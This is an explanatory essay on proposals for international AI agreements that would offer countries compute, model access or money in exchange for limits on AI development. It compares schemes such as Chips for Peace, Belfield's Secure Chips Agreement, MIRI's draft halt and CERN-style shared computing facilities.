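# Offering AI benefits and access in exchange for limits on AI development

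## The bargain: what is offered and what is given up

Several proposals for the international control of artificial intelligence (AI) would restrict some countries more tightly than others and offer the more restricted ones computing power, use of the leading models, technology or money in exchange. Their proponents expect very capable AI systems to endanger people everywhere, whichever country builds them, and so want as many countries as possible to join an agreement. The offer is meant to give a reason to join to countries that would otherwise expect to lose by joining.

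Such an agreement might involve two countries that both have companies able to train AI models. Training means running very large amounts of data through specialised chips until a model can do useful work. Country A may train models of any size, but Country B may train only models that use less than an agreed amount of computation. In return, A promises B continued use of A's best models and a yearly payment. B must comply at once, and inspectors can check that it does, while most of what A offers is promised for later years.

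The restriction on B is an *unequal limit*, a restriction on AI development that binds some countries more tightly than others, in its wording or in its effect. This one is unequal in its wording, but a rule with the same wording for everyone can still be unequal in effect, because countries start from different positions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) put the United States' share of the world's AI *compute* at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Compute is the chips and data-centre capacity on which developers train and run AI models. If every country stopped training new *frontier models*, the general-purpose models among the most capable at a given time, American companies would keep the ones they already had and most of the chips to run them on. A country halfway through a programme to catch up would have to stop before it had caught up.

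A gives B a *side payment*, something of value that a party receives so that it accepts an agreement it would otherwise refuse. The promise about models is also an *access guarantee*, a promise that a country will be able to keep using specified AI models, chips or computing power. Both are subject to a *commitment problem*, the difficulty of trusting a promise that its maker will later have reason and power to break. The problem is acute here because a limit that works may widen A's lead over B and so increase A's power to break its promises.

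*Benefit-sharing* is the wider term for any deliberate effort to give other countries AI resources, access to AI systems, or part of the money AI earns. Usage varies, and *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) builds a restriction into the term by making the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities one of its three pillars. Defining the benefit and the restriction separately makes it easier to see when a recipient has given up nothing. Most of the national AI partnerships that governments and companies have set up so far, such as OpenAI for Countries, require no restraint from the recipient.

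### What a country can receive

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts offers by the stage of production the benefit comes from. A provider can share the resources that go into AI, access to the finished systems, or the financial proceeds. A country that has accepted a lasting limit also needs to know who can take the benefit back, which varies as much within these categories as between them.

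Resources include compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. One of the report's examples is a shared pool of compute, modelled on the way several states jointly fund particle-physics research at CERN. Whoever runs the pool can shut a member out. Dennis and colleagues see it as an advantage of cloud computing that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. Chips on a country's own soil are harder to take back, though that may not last. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements; four included kill-switches for chips, and three included licences in the chip's firmware. A provider cannot take back knowledge it has taught, but the people who learned it may leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there in 2022.

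Offers of access to AI systems include loans from the US Export-Import Bank, a government lender, which authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 for foreign purchases of American AI technology. The usual form of access is *hosted access*, in which the user reaches a model over a network while its owner keeps the model. Both the owner and the owner's government can cut the user off. On 2 June 2026 the American company Anthropic opened Claude Mythos 5, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, to European organisations including the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to exclude every foreign national, then lifted the order on 1 July. The order was an *export control*, a government rule that restricts which foreigners may receive a technology.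 According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern and forced the company to switch the model off for all customers. Europe had accepted no limit in exchange for Mythos, so the episode is evidence about how reliable hosted access is, but not about what a country would want in return for restraint.

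An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters are published, so that anyone with enough compute can run and adapt it. Nobody can withdraw such a model if a danger appears later, so a provider that fears misuse will hesitate to release one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches a middle option, in which a leading state would load its model onto other states' specially built chips. The leading state could not retract the model, and the recipients could use it in full privacy, while the chips kept it secure. Dennis and colleagues caution that hardware controls of this general sort still need a good deal of research.

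The best-known proposal for sharing proceeds is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would pledge in advance to give away a portion of any profits above a very high threshold. Recipients keep what they have already been paid, but future payments depend on the donor, and the record is poor. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues note that by January 2025 the press was reporting that the company planned to drop the arrangement. Their report also includes the option of a public fund that owns shares in AI companies outright, which would probably depend less on anyone's continuing goodwill.

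### Which motives involve restraint

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit-sharing. Two of these are economic growth in poorer countries and technological self-determination, which is a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and without undue outside control. People who act on either of these two motives want the recipient to have the benefit whether or not it agrees to anything in return. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a strict condition, such as a ban on developing competing models, might undermine the independence that the sharing was supposed to build.

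The remaining motive is geopolitical and covers four aims, two of which require no limit on AI development. A government may share defensive tools because a cyberattack or an epidemic abroad could spread to its own territory, much as the United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China, to prevent collisions in orbit. It may also want allies and customers, and ask for diplomatic support or help enforcing export controls in return.

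The other two aims involve payment for restraint. A government can reserve benefits for countries that join a safety agreement, as in the Chips for Peace proposal, named after Atoms for Peace, the American nuclear programme of the 1950s. It can also try to make an AI race less intense by promising trailing countries a share of the winner's gains. If the promise is credible, a trailing country may do better by spending less and collecting its share than by spending heavily on an uncertain attempt to win.

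One objection to this last argument in the report is that, in some models of AI competition, sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, which raises the follower's chance of winning and so draws it into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. It therefore matters which benefit is offered. Chips on the recipient's own soil are among the benefits it can most safely count on keeping, but they would also help it break the limit. Hosted access is less helpful for building a rival model and much easier to cut off.

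Some offers are relief from a penalty that the provider itself imposed. Dennis and colleagues describe how leading states could place new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, and then offer to ease the controls in return for concessions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) openly relies on a milder version of this pressure. Once a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips exists, states would join to keep buying the chips, whether or not they agreed with the regime, though large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia "could chafe". Such a country is better off joining than staying out, but may be worse off than before the regime was proposed, so whether it has received a side payment depends on which comparison its government makes.

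### What a country might give up

The limits in current proposals differ a good deal in what they ask. A recipient might have to accept one or several of the following:

- No training above a threshold. In the regime that *The Closing Window* (2026) considers, states prohibit training runs above a stated amount of compute and verify that their rivals do the same.
- Limits on research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict work towards more capable general models while permitting narrow ones. It puts the number of people with the relevant skills at thousands or tens of thousands.
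- No independent chip industry. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that halts production at any chip factory it cannot track and presumes against exports of chip-making equipment to countries outside. Two of their eight proposals would cap chip production.
- Inspections. Seven of the eight would send inspectors to data centres. Where a country has received technology under the agreement, such visits form part of the *safeguards*: inspections and accounting that check that it uses the technology only as agreed.
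- Safety rules. Four of the eight require an authority's approval before training begins, and two would license developers or users.
- No re-export. Under a certification scheme in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), certified states would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones.
- No use of a rival's equipment, or no part in a rival's projects. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft US State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026. In the draft, membership of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

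The last condition demands loyalty in a country's choice of partners but does not limit AI development, since the country remains free to train any model it can. What a country gives up under the other conditions depends on its circumstances. A country with no large data centres that accepts a training threshold gives up only the option of building later, whereas a ban on re-export could hurt a trading hub immediately. Koopmanschap and Barten find that much of this machinery could work technically, but they leave legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions out of their analysis, so their finding does not show which governments would accept it.

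How much a government gives up also depends on how long the limits last. Broad limits forgo some of the benefits of AI, which is why most proposals envisage an eventual end, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). But the end may have no fixed date. The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence would run until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and its conditions for lifting the restrictions remain open to debate. A government can make a rough estimate of what it would lose over ten years, but would struggle to do so for an indefinite period. The benefits offered in return can be even vaguer. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the article on sharing benefits commits each party to collaborate in good faith on "effective measures", but does not specify a sum, model or quantity of compute.

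### Income, security and standing

A country that accepts a limit can lose the income its own models would have earned and any services that only those models would have provided. Money can compensate for this loss, and cheap access to someone else's models can partly do so. The right sum is hard to determine when nobody knows what the forbidden models would have been worth, but in principle some sum would be large enough.

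A loss of security is harder to compensate. The government fears what others may do with AI that it lacks, or that a supplier will cut it off during a crisis. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes states that cannot build frontier models as facing a choice between dependency and weakness, and an unequal limit could make that position permanent. Money helps little if nobody will sell the country protection when it needs it. Access that the provider cannot revoke would help more. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the think-tank group that advises the G7, recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses, though these protect a country only as far as they can be enforced. The work on hardware-enabled guarantees goes further and considers a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI compute. Inspections of the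 less restricted country would also help, since they would give the more restricted one some warning.

*Standing* is a state's recognised rank and its right to equal treatment, as distinct from its wealth or security. A prosperous and well-defended country may still object that the agreement ranks it below another. Changing the rule itself would address that objection most directly. The agreement could set the same threshold for everyone, send the same inspectors to every capital, give countries a real vote on when the limit moves, or fix a date on which the distinction between the two classes of country ends. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, concede that sharing money may not answer concerns about self-determination and participation. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey likewise distinguish access to a model from a say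 in how its developer trains and oversees it. Many countries also have little part in international AI governance. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations count showing that, of seven recent international initiatives, only the G7 members had joined all seven and 118 countries had joined none.

The nuclear precedent gives some reason to think standing matters. ICT4Peace (2026) notes that the non-proliferation regime paired its restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. Even so, according to Dennis and colleagues, the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious over time. That inequality concerns weapons, though, so states may resent it for reasons of security as much as rank. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue more broadly that international benefit-sharing has rarely reduced imbalances of power. Their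 main example is genetic resources, where poorer countries supplied material for research and usually failed to get the resulting medical products. The example doesn't show how those countries would have felt about a generous promise that the provider kept.

A single limit can cause all three losses, and a government's statements are a poor guide to which matters most to it. A government that wants more money has reason to talk about dignity, because a grievance without an obvious price may draw a higher offer. A government that resents its rank may prefer to cite economic damage, which sounds more reasonable in a negotiation. What ends the complaint is better evidence. If a bigger payment does, the main loss was probably income. If the government turns down a bigger payment and later signs a less generous agreement that treats it as an equal, standing is the better explanation, provided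 that its security did not improve in the meantime.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

Nobody has yet run that test on an AI agreement, so the evidence has to come from several other sources. Researchers can use bargaining theory to work out when an exchange would benefit both sides and when its promises would hold. But they must first assume what each side values, and whether a government would trade rank for money is the point in dispute. Experiments can vary the size of a payment while holding everything else fixed, which makes it possible to distinguish an offer that is too low from one that offends. However, the participants are rarely deciding for a state, and the stakes are usually small.

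In the historical cases, governments faced real limits and real offers. But there are few such cases, and in most of them income, security and standing were all at issue, so it is hard to say which one moved the government. Nuclear technology also had a narrower range of civilian uses than AI has. Governments' current conduct has the advantage of concerning AI itself. But most of today's partnerships require no restraint, so a government's eagerness to join one is evidence of how much it wants the technology, but little evidence of what it would accept in exchange for a lower rank.

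## Proposed agreements that pay for restraint

None of the agreements described here has been adopted. Researchers wrote most of them, and the drafts range from a few paragraphs in a longer essay to a treaty text with commentary on its articles. They differ a good deal in how much restraint they would require. Some would let a member train models of any size under supervision, while the most demanding would stop everyone, including the United States and China, from training large new models.

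### Chips for Peace and the Oxford framework

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a group of states, led by the United States and its democratic allies, whose members would make three commitments. They would hold domestic frontier AI developers to a common safety standard. The members that stood to gain most from AI would pay for programmes to spread its benefits, especially to members in the Global South. All members would work together to keep high-risk systems away from non-members, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of the other two commitments, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them.

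The limit on members is fairly mild. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities, and a developer could often release a more dangerous one if it took suitable precautions. The safety rule would be worded the same for every member, and at first it would mostly affect American companies, because they train most of the leading models. The export controls are more unequal. They would restrict states outside the group and also threaten any member that hoped to build frontier models on chips that other members could withhold.

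O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. He proposes that member states negotiate the standards, a central organisation publish them, and each government enforce them at home. To check compliance, the organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would assess one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The most powerful members would also use their own intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software. O'Keefe admits that nobody yet knows whether such checks can work at an acceptable cost. He also expects governments to police private companies more willingly than their own AI projects.

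Recipients could choose from a list that includes subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for *inference* (running a trained model), training for local staff, and cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to help design the package from the start, partly for practical reasons. Some people in the Global South think earlier programmes, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), fell short of their promises, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He doesn't estimate how large the package would have to be, and says we are far from knowing what an attractive and just one would look like.

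The Oxford framework of December 2025, by Adan and colleagues, covers similar ground with more attention to the recipients. Its pillars are non-proliferation, the redistribution of economic gains, and technology transfer with capacity-building. It also outlines what countries of the Global Majority, where most of the world's people live, would need before they could use the help. The framework offers a toolkit of mechanisms rather than a single bargain. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access "under conditions of safety", which could require only that recipients use the technology responsibly, a much smaller concession than giving up a national AI programme. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also recommends "controlled" transfers of compute, algorithms and data, along with AI development funds at the United Nations and the World Bank. It justifies both as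 ways to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, an aim a donor could pursue without asking the recipient for any restraint.

### Offers from a country or coalition in the lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sketched a much harsher bargain in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in AI, partly by denying its adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. It would use that lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in exchange for their support, an offer Amodei likened to Atoms for Peace. He hoped that even the coalition's adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and take the benefits than to face a superior opponent.

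The coalition accepts no limit under this plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* classes the essay with plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents". Most recipients would give political support in return, rather than restrict AI. Only the adversaries would receive something for giving up their own programmes, and by then they would have little bargaining power.

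In September 2026 Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which is about slowing the leading developers too. According to the news agency ANI, it proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these is itself an offer to a country that slows down, though an agreement on global cooperation might well need to include one.

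Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* looks at the exchange in terms of American self-interest. In one of its examples, the United States gives allies monitored access to unreleased advanced models, and the allies take steps at home to stop the spread of weaponised AI. A competitor might receive narrow models useful mainly for defence in return for stopping certain high-risk projects and not stealing the *weights*, or trained parameters, of American models.

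Monitored access lets the provider control quite finely how much it gives. It could offer models one to three generations old, filter their answers, limit their speed, or monitor their use in real time. Justen suspects that this would be too little for a state giving up something large, such as its own advanced AI programme. Such a state might demand what he calls power-sharing: the weights themselves, offensive military technology, or a veto over how the leading models are developed and used. Otherwise the state could make a large sacrifice while the United States kept control of everything it had promised to share, which is the commitment problem again. Justen acknowledges that the line between benefits and power is blurred, since a very large and irrevocable payment would also make the recipient more powerful.

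Justen does not draft a particular agreement, but he lists ways to make one more credible. An international body could inspect both sides, or the two sides could inspect each other. They could deposit money with a neutral third party, which would withhold it from a side that broke the agreement. They could also take reversible steps. China, for instance, could halt its programme without dismantling it, then restart if the United States defaulted. In a footnote, Justen raises the more basic difficulty that the American government may not own what it would be offering. If the gains from AI go mainly to companies, the government will have more tax revenue but no models to trade. Justen thinks it is too early to rule out a partnership with the companies close enough to give the government models to offer.

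### A treaty on access to chips

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes building on the export controls that the United States and its allies already apply to advanced chips. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries gain access to AI. Under a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members could export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that complied with the Agency's standards.

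A state could keep training frontier models and still qualify, as long as it regulated them. Regulation might eventually include assessing the risks of each large training run in advance and letting a regulator refuse permission. In return, the state could import the chips, and the Agency might help it train staff and build infrastructure. Every state would have to meet the same requirements, but the states that produce the chips have most of the power. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and thinks the treaty would need only a small group like this to participate actively.

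Verification would begin with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique ID and records every owner. Auditors would then inspect a random sample of chips. Later generations of chips could help prove their own location. An inspector's computer would send a coded challenge and time the reply, which would arrive slightly late if a chip that was supposed to be in Europe were in China. A state that failed the Agency's test would lose access to new chips until it complied again.

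Belfield thinks the Agency would be more likely to consist of American allies than to include China, because of antagonism between the US and China, Chinese anger at the existing controls, and Western fears of espionage. O'Keefe warns that if China builds an independent chip industry, Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened unless China were a member. Both schemes therefore work only while their founders control the chip supply.

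### A halt led by the United States and China

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft agreement on superintelligence in November 2025. They want nobody to build AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until somebody knows how to do it safely, which could take decades. No party could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ operations, and training runs above 10²² would need prior approval. The United States and China would face the same limits as everyone else, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead.

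The parties are much less equal in making decisions. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement, and each member would have a veto. The Council could amend the text by consensus and would not have to adopt amendments that other parties recommended. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve every training run above the lower threshold, in any country. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site would also need consensus on the Council, so either power could block a visit to its own territory. Both powers would also run their own verification, with full access to the agreement's data. Other parties could still use their own intelligence services, but few of these are comparable to the American and Chinese ones. The draft allows the Council to add members, and Council members would pay the regular budget.

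In return for accepting the limits, a country could own, buy and in some cases make AI chips under supervision, and could keep running existing models. Countries outside the agreement could not buy the chips. Scher and colleagues describe the ability to hold chips "without a protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join. But a country that could have bought the chips anyway would mostly be avoiding a penalty that the agreement itself creates. The draft also does not guarantee access to other countries' models, which a party could use only if the owner agreed.

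In a follow-up post, MIRI proposes somewhat more generous terms. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and wealthier parties should give poorer ones technical assistance and share their costs. But MIRI also lists heavy penalties for staying out, including import bans on AI services, restrictions on raw materials, and sabotage of prohibited research. The package will look mostly like a threat to a government unless it accepts MIRI's view that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. A government that accepts this view may need little extra inducement, because the halt is itself a large benefit.

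The checks are the most intrusive of any proposal here. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, into facilities declared to the agreement's technical body. Inspectors might install cameras, measure power use, rerun samples of the work and interview researchers. Some chips might have a mechanism that let the Council switch them off. A violator could face closer monitoring, the surrender of its hardware and sanctions, with cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres as a last resort. A country that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its large clusters, and could still be attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggest reaching it in stages.

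### When a recipient breaks the agreement and keeps the benefit

All of these schemes face a design problem that O'Keefe describes in discussing benefit-sharing. The benefits must be generous enough to attract members and justify the restrictions. But a state might join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them, better equipped to build the systems the agreement was meant to prevent. O'Keefe concludes that benefits must be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection", and that the whole scheme may depend on finding technical and political tools that achieve both.

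Expelling a state solves only part of this problem, because it ends future deliveries but recovers nothing the state already has. How much the state keeps varies a good deal among the main kinds of benefit.

A provider of hosted access can cut off a recipient that breaks the agreement, leaving it with very little, but can just as easily cut off one that has kept every promise. T7 calls present access to AI "fragile and reversible", and points out that war or natural disaster could interrupt it even if the provider meant well. A hospital with other suppliers can probably tolerate that risk, but a government that has closed its own AI programme in exchange for access has fewer alternatives.

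A recipient with enough chips can run a model from transferred weights for as long as it likes, and can retrain it to remove any restrictions. Transferring an older model would limit the damage, but that model would also be worth less as payment. Scher and colleagues face the same problem with existing open-weight models, and try only to prevent large-scale retraining of them. Locking transferred weights inside specially built chips might solve the problem, but the technique is unproven.

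Chips are the hardest to judge. Belfield argues that they are difficult to stockpile because a new generation makes the old one uncompetitive within years or even months, so a state that broke the rules would keep its chips but soon fall behind. This is reassuring if the worry is a country that wants a leading AI industry for the long term. It is much less so if one training run could do the damage, since Belfield says such a run takes months, well within the chips' useful life. Scher and colleagues accept that a state with existing chips might break out of the agreement before others could stop it. They would still allow the chips, to preserve the safe uses of AI, and rely on supervision and the threat of force.

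One intermediate design is to supply chips with slow connections, which would be useful mainly for inference, because with the methods of 2025 training a large model required far faster connections between chips than running one did. But the recipient might replace the connections, and inspectors would have to be present to notice. Belfield describes chips that would need a regularly renewed electronic certificate to keep working, which would make a chip on the recipient's soil almost as easy to revoke as hosted access. Factory equipment is a worse risk than chips, because it can go on producing them for years after a country has left the agreement. The MIRI draft would therefore presume approval for chip sales between parties but require the Council's consensus for equipment sales. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that spreading compute to many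 states could make it harder for them to coordinate on its responsible use.

Cash does quite well on O'Keefe's test. A country that defects keeps the payments it has already received, but it loses the rest if they come in yearly instalments, and it cannot use the money to train a model unless somebody will sell it the chips. Dennis and colleagues find that sharing proceeds gives recipients the most flexibility, although it is hard to implement. However, money is a poor substitute for taking part in AI development, which matters a good deal if the country has to give up its own AI industry.

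A mixture of money paid in instalments, hosted models for everyday use, and a limited stock of supervised chips for essential services might therefore work better than any single benefit. The underlying conflict would remain, because anything that makes it easier for the provider to withdraw a benefit from a country that breaks the agreement also makes it easier to withdraw it from one that complies.

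### Whether AI has an equivalent of weapons-grade uranium

The nuclear analogy behind several of these proposals is weak because AI has no clear technical line between harmless and dangerous uses. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched far below the level a weapon needs, so nuclear inspectors know roughly what to look for. O'Keefe calls his own comparison between AI chips and highly enriched uranium imperfect, because the chips have a much wider range of harmless uses. Scher and colleagues say that even the boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips is unclear. They would prefer to limit a model's abilities rather than the amount of computation used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

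Belfield replies that a trained model may be intangible, but making one is very physical. In September 2024, he thought that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Such a run would need tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the demand of a city of a million people. Many steps in the production of AI chips also depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

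This shows that inspectors could find the largest training runs, but not that only the largest are dangerous. Unlike the enrichment level that a bomb requires, the computation needed for a given AI ability falls each year, by a factor of three according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored, can do that in about a week.

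The MIRI draft deals with this by banning research into better training methods as well as large training runs. That may be the only consistent answer, but a country that joined would then be giving up a field of science along with its largest data centres, and would presumably want more in return.

If existing models became able to do much of the work of AI research, Scher and colleagues say, an agreement would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. In August 2025 they judged that models then were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. But permission to run existing models is most of what the draft offers an ordinary member, so controls on use could reduce what members get, and this benefit becomes less secure as those models improve.

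### Markets and coercion

A country may also be reluctant to accept a limit in return for something it could buy. A good deal of AI spreads passively through markets, which Wiaterek and Snoeij distinguish from deliberate benefit-sharing. Justen expects some frontier technology to reach other countries as American companies sell their products abroad, but he expects that companies may not sell the general models that are easiest to misuse, especially if they work closely with the government. O'Keefe adds that AI tends towards winner-take-all outcomes, in which the first countries to develop it could take an outsized share of the gains and make it harder for others to catch up.

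These replies are plausible when the offer is access to the most capable models or large sums of money. They are weaker when the offer is ordinary commercial services, which a recipient could probably have had without an agreement. If China offers comparable technology with fewer conditions, recipients will want even more in exchange for restraint. A coalition could offer more or block the alternatives, though blocking them begins to look like coercion.

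Belfield expects critics to object that his treaty, like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. He answers that the chip controls already exist and both American parties support them, so a treaty would at least give excluded countries a way back in. That is a fair point about China, which the controls target, but it does not help a country that could previously buy chips freely and would now have to pass a test first. O'Keefe's suggestions go further towards meeting the complaint. He would give recipients a part in designing the benefits, and he thinks members may want formal procedures to restrain the strongest among them. MIRI argues instead that if superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, a country that stays out is putting others at risk, and they are entitled to put pressure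 on it. This argument holds if its premise is true, but the governments under most pressure are likely to be those that doubt it.

Generous payments could also encourage the AI development they are meant to limit. Justen warns that if states expect a reward for slowing down, they may first speed up their AI programmes so that they have more to give up. An agreement could reduce this incentive by basing payments on the state of a country's programme at some past date, although that would leave out countries that started later.

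The table compares the five proposals that describe a specific exchange.

| Proposal | Who faces limits | What they receive | Who decides | Checks on compliance | What a violator loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe, Chips for Peace | Members' frontier developers; non-members through export controls | Model access, inference capacity, training, cash | Member states jointly | Inspections, peer review, national intelligence | Membership, frontier chips and software |
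| Amodei, 2024 essay | Adversaries of a democratic coalition | A share of AI's benefits | The coalition | No detailed scheme | The benefits; faces a stronger opponent |
| Justen | Allies or competitors that make a commitment | Monitored model access, money, security help | Mainly the United States | International or mutual inspection, chip mechanisms | Access, deposited money |
| Belfield, Secure Chips Agreement | States that want advanced chips | Chip imports, help with skills and infrastructure | Chip-producing states and an international agency | Chip registry, audits, later inspections | New chips, until it complies |
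| Scher and colleagues, draft halt | All parties, including the United States and China | Supervised chips, continued use of existing models | A council of the United States and China, each with a veto | Declared data centres, on-site inspectors, interviews | Hardware and trade; force as a last resort |

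## Proposals for shared international computing facilities

Several proposals would make countries part-owners of a large computing facility, rather than only customers, as they are with hosted access. Governments would jointly fund the facility, send delegates to its governing body, and post their own staff there.

Part-ownership would give a member a claim on the chips and on any models the facility trained. A vote would give the member a say in what the facility does and who may use it. Many of these proposals are modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where each of the 23 member states sends two delegates to the governing council, according to *AI relevant regulation CERN*. Staff who worked on site would learn how to train and run large models and could take that knowledge home. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future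 Generations (CFG), a European think tank, predicts that much of the benefit would spread this way.

These rights benefit a member only if it can enforce them. Iran held a stake in Eurodif, a uranium-enrichment plant in France, but never received any enriched uranium from it. Every facility has a host government that can cut its electricity or keep foreign staff out, and the chip supplier's government can stop deliveries.

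*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a count by the Simon Institute of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the label "CERN for AI". They range from an institute that tests models to a joint project that builds them. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage acknowledges that his own definition of the term leaves open which countries would take part, what would induce them to join, and how they would make decisions. A government would want to know all of this before it accepted limits on its AI development in return for membership.

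### A facility that trains models for its members

Under the most ambitious design, members would train frontier models jointly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives two reasons for this. Members could share the cost of a very large cluster, and one project may be easier to make safe and secure than many if each additional developer adds large risks.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would acquire or develop leading models and distribute them. It might work like Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of poorer countries. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that governments could offer membership as an incentive to regulate AI more strictly or restrict its military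 use. The Collaborative might also ease an AI race, since a country that fell behind would still belong to a capable coalition. But models powerful enough to have this effect would be dangerous if they spread, so Ho and colleagues think the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that have already joined the governance regime. The first option could exclude some of the countries whose restraint matters most.

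The Future of Life Institute (2024) ties the facility to a limit more directly. One site would carry out all frontier training and share the resulting models under an international agency's supervision. As in Belfield's treaty, only countries that made a verifiable commitment could build up large amounts of compute. The rule would formally be the same for every member, since all would give up frontier training at home, but the countries that already have frontier companies would give up the most, which is unusual among these proposals. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a less even arrangement, in which the United States would lead a joint training project with its allies and seek agreements with adversaries only in the last phase.

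CFG's proposal is the most detailed on how such an institution would run. Sensitive work would take place at one secure site, while other projects and computing hubs would be spread around Europe so that more countries gained from the spending. Political representatives of the member countries would sit on the board and set strategy, leaving daily decisions to the managers. CFG worries that governments with more control over funding would favour projects that help their own industries. The first members would be European states and trusted partners such as Canada, and a tiered membership might let in others later. CERN already has a similar arrangement, with India and Pakistan as associate members that pay less and have limited votes. A lower tier would make membership cheaper for poorer countries, but would also formally give them a lower status.

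Members who train a model together need to agree on what to train and who receives the result more than on how to divide computing hours. Under CFG's three-stage proposal, the institution would publish its models while that was safe, then license the weights of riskier ones to vetted firms, and finally keep the most dangerous ones on its own machines, where others could only send them requests. In the last stage, members would have only hosted access to those models, although they would own part of the host and might share in the revenue. CFG's proposal would also limit what visiting staff could learn, because partners' access would depend on trust and security clearance.

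Under this design, the host would have a great deal of power, since it could interrupt a training run partway through. Seifert recounts in *All sounds good except when you look* that CERN's founders considered Danish, Dutch, Swiss and French sites before settling on Geneva. A small neutral state might again be the most acceptable host, but it would probably have little experience of building at this scale. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) finds that three countries account for 81% of the world's AI-oriented data-centre capacity. Members could keep copies of the weights elsewhere as insurance, but each copy would also need protection from theft.

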